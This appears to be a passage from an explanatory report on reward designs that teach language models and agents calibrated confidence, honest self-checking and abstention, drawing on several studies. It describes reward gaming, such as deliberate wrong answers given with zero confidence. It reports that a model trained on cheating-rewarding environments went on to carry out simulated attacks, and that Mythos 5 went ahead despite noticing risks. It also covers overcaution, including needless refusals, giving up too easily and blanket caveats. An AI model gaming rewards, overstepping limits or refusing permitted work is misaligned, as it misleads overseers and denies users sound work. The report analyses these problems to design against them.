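A model that must either answer or decline gives no indication of how close the decision was. To reward a useful percentage, a designer needs a scoring rule that favors honesty. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is 70%, the average penalty is

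0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q² = (q − 0.7)² + 0.21

If a model has a 70% chance of being right, its average squared penalty is smallest when its stated confidence q is exactly 0.7. If the penalty were the plain difference instead of its square, the model would lose 0.42 on average by saying 70% and only 0.30 by claiming to be certain.

A model that cared only about the Brier score could cheat by giving answers it knows are wrong and stating 0% confidence, which earns a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by combining the score with the usual point for a right answer. In their method, RLCR, the reward is

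(1 if right, 0 if wrong) − (q − outcome)²

A model that states its true chance p of being right then earns p − p(1 − p), or p², on average. A deliberate mistake with 0% confidence earns 0, so the model always does at least as well by giving the answer it thinks most likely. Some other scoring rules that reward honest confidence don't guarantee this. With a logarithmic penalty, a model with a 30% chance of being right would lose about 0.31 points on average by trying its best, so it would score higher by making a deliberate mistake.

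Damani and colleagues trained a small model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each normally comes with the two paragraphs needed to answer it, but the researchers removed one or both from two thirds of the questions. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions, covering trivia, mathematics, common sense and science:

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
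|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary RL | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The row for ordinary RL is evidence about closed training in general. On the task it trained on, the model became more accurate and its calibration error fell, but on the other sets its accuracy hardly changed and its calibration error rose. Ma and colleagues could not have seen this second effect because they tested only on the type of problem they had trained on.

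RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and halved it elsewhere, so a good part of the improvement carried over. But the remaining error of 0.21 is large enough that a user who saw only the HotpotQA result would trust the model's percentages too much. On unfamiliar questions, the model also still gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

The reward reduced error much more than instructions to think about uncertainty did. Asking the ordinary model to write an analysis of its doubts lowered its error on the other sets only from 0.46 to 0.39. The RLCR model had an error of 0.26 even without writing one.

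In one variation, the researchers showed a model 500 examples of written doubts before training it on mathematics. It was the best calibrated of the mathematics-trained models, but its accuracy on unfamiliar questions fell from 47.8% before training to 43.8% afterwards.

### Agents that check their own work

Agents have more evidence than models answering from memory because they can see the results of their actions. In *Closing the Reflection Gap*, Zhu (2026) trained agents to answer questions by querying a database. After seeing the query results, each agent marks its own answer as right or wrong.

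Ordinary RL gives it little reason to mark honestly. A wrong answer gets the same low reward whether or not the agent flagged it, so the update discourages the honest flag along with the mistake. If the agent gets the answer right but marks it wrong, the update encourages the needless doubt. Zhu's remedy is a bonus of 0.1 points whenever the mark matches the outcome. The bonus stops after two thirds of the training, so that the agent can then concentrate on the task. These are the results for the largest agent:

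| Training | Questions answered correctly | Answers marked wrong that were right | Answers marked right that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 54.3% | 25.0% |
| Ordinary RL | 75.1% | 44.4% | 22.8% |
| RL with the bonus | 76.5% | 7.7% | 22.4% |

The bonus nearly eliminated false alarms, but did almost nothing about overconfidence. The published averages also imply that the agent rarely expressed doubt at all. If it marked a share x of its answers as wrong, then

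0.776 × (1 − x) + 0.077 × x = 0.765

which gives an x of about 1.6%, although 23.5% of the answers were wrong. The agent therefore caught only about 6% of its mistakes. By the same calculation, the agent with ordinary RL caught about 14%. The bonus made each warning more reliable while making warnings rarer, and a supervisor who wants to catch mistakes might prefer the agent without it.

A smaller agent that could make only one query per question did better, catching nearly 30% of its mistakes compared with 26% under ordinary RL. Raising the bonus to 0.2 and keeping it throughout training improved a small agent's marks but reduced its accuracy by one point. All the tests used database questions, so they can't show whether the agent would judge its work better in a different job.

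Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, applied the Brier score to whole episodes. The agent states its confidence at every step, and the score compares each forecast with whether the run eventually succeeded. Hathidara trained a small model this way on two sets of text games, ALFWorld and TextWorld, and on a simulated web shop.

Four versions of the reward reduced the calibration error on ALFWorld from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Only about 6% of its steps belonged to successful runs, and its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that always reported 6% confidence would have had almost no calibration error, but its confidence would not have helped anyone tell successful runs from failed ones.

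More usefully, the agent also got better at assigning higher confidence to successful runs than to failed ones. Its ranking score rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79 over the first three steps. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful runs rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agent's success rate stayed at about 20% after training.

Hathidara then separated two skills that this ranking score combines: knowing which tasks are hard, and knowing whether the current attempt at a task is going well. On ALFWorld, the improvement came from the first skill, with no clear improvement in the second. On TextWorld, the agent did get better at telling good attempts from bad ones in its first few steps, but the improvement disappeared over the whole run.

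A supervisor can use the first skill to decide which tasks to give to a person. It is less useful when a lock has changed since yesterday, because the task still looks like one the agent usually completes. Noticing the change requires the second skill. Hathidara trained the model separately for each environment, so the experiments don't show whether either skill carries over between environments. In the web shop, the forecasts improved considerably on recorded runs, but the live test was inconclusive because the agent hardly ever succeeded.

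### Questions with a piece missing

Designers of closed environments normally remove tasks that have no solution, but Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) included some in *Abstain-R1*. They used pairs of mathematics problems created by Song and colleagues, who had found that models trained with RL tend to invent missing information and answer anyway. In one problem, the model has to find x² + y without being given the value of y.

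About 30% of the training problems had no answer. On these, the model received 0.3 points for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing. On the solvable problems, it received 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lost 1 point for saying "I don't know". It also received a point for following the required format.

These rewards teach the model to say when a problem is unsolvable, but give it no reason to admit that a solvable problem is too hard for it. On a solvable problem, even a wild guess scores better than "I don't know", however hard the problem is. Suppose the model would solve 60% of the solvable problems and could always explain what was missing from the unsolvable ones. If it thinks a problem is unsolvable with probability u, answering has an expected reward of 0.6(1 − u) and declining has an expected reward of u − (1 − u), so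 declining is better only when u is above about 62%.

Liang and colleagues tested several versions of a small model on a mixture of solvable and unsolvable questions:

| Model | Declined unsolvable questions | Declined solvable questions | Solved solvable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Trained without unsolvable problems | 4.4% | 0.5% | 67.5% |
| Full training | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
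| Full training, no penalty for needless refusals | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% |

Training only on solvable problems almost eliminated "I don't know" answers, which fits the prediction that closed training removes a habit it never rewards. It also produced the most accurate model by about ten points, so the fully trained model's caution came with a substantial loss of accuracy. Liang and colleagues describe that model's performance on solvable questions as preserved. This is true relative to the original model, but not relative to what the same model could have achieved if trained only on solvable problems.

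The original model declined 59.2% of the unsolvable questions, up from 9.4%, when its prompt included five worked examples, one of them unsolvable. Some of this gain may come from learning the required wording, since the test counted only refusals in a particular format. But the model also correctly explained what was missing in 44.4% of cases, up from 0.6%. It had much of the necessary knowledge but didn't use it without a reminder, like Matsnev's agents, which rarely asked about incomplete requests until a prompt told them to check.

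The caution partly carried over to two other sets of questions. The trained model declined 40.1% of unanswerable questions instead of 30.0% on one, and 91.4% instead of 82.3% on the other. These gains are much smaller than the 59 points on the main test, although the second set left little room for improvement. Liang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the behavior would transfer to open-ended work or to agents that use tools.

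### Impossible tasks that reward cheating or stopping

An impossible task can teach an agent either to make up a result or to report the problem, depending on what the grader rewards. Suppose an agent has to summarize sales figures from a file that doesn't exist. If the grader checks only that there is a summary, it will reward made-up figures and give nothing for an honest report that the file is missing. A grader that accounts for the missing file can reward the honest report and reject the made-up figures.

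Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments that rewarded only cheating. The model then carried out simulated attacks that Anthropic's ordinary models did not, so what it learned extended beyond the training tasks. The experiment doesn't show how much harm a few flawed tasks do in a large and mostly sound training set, but such tasks may be common. When Anthropic reviewed the environments it uses to train its production models, it flagged more than 10% of them as possibly flawed.

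Anthropic altered environments so that only stopping honestly earned a reward, then compared versions of Mythos 5 trained with and without more of these environments. The average score for biased reasoning, which favors whatever conclusion lets the model continue, was about 2.8 with them and 4.1 without. This is better evidence than a comparison between different models because the versions shared most of their training.

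It is still evidence about how the model reasons, and the replays showed that Mythos 5 could notice a risk and go ahead anyway. Less biased reasoning might therefore make the model notice more risks without making it stop. To show that caution carried over, a test would need to measure the model's actions at a type of boundary that none of the altered environments included.

### When stopping pays too well

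Many people worry that agents rewarded for stopping will give up too easily. Suppose one task in ten is impossible, and an agent earns 1 point for solving a task or for honestly stopping on an impossible one, and 0 otherwise. An agent that can't tell which tasks are impossible averages 0.1 points per task if it always stops and 0.9 × p if it always tries, where p is its chance of solving a solvable task. It does better by giving up whenever p is below about 11%.

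That would also limit what the agent can learn. It learns hard tasks from its rare successes, and if it gives up whenever its chance of success is below 11%, it never has those successes. It explores less, and its chance of success stays low.

Penalizing needless stops reduces this problem, as it did for Liang and colleagues, but their model still declined a fifth of the questions it should have answered. The penalty also applies when an agent stops because a solvable task is beyond its ability, even though a user would often want it to stop then.

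Rewarding questions has a similar drawback. An agent that asks about everything will catch every incomplete request, but its user has to answer all the needless questions. Subtracting some reward for each question, as in the example with the mentor, gives the agent a reason to be selective. The designer then has to decide how to weigh a person's time against the harm of a mistake, and the right penalty for an online shop would be far too high for a hospital.

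Rewards for honesty are harder to get right when a grader judges a whole report. A model can earn such a reward by adding caveats to everything, including sound work. The Brier score and Zhu's bonus are less vulnerable to this, because the model also loses points for doubting a right answer. But they need a clear outcome to compare with the model's doubt, and a long report on an open question may not have one.
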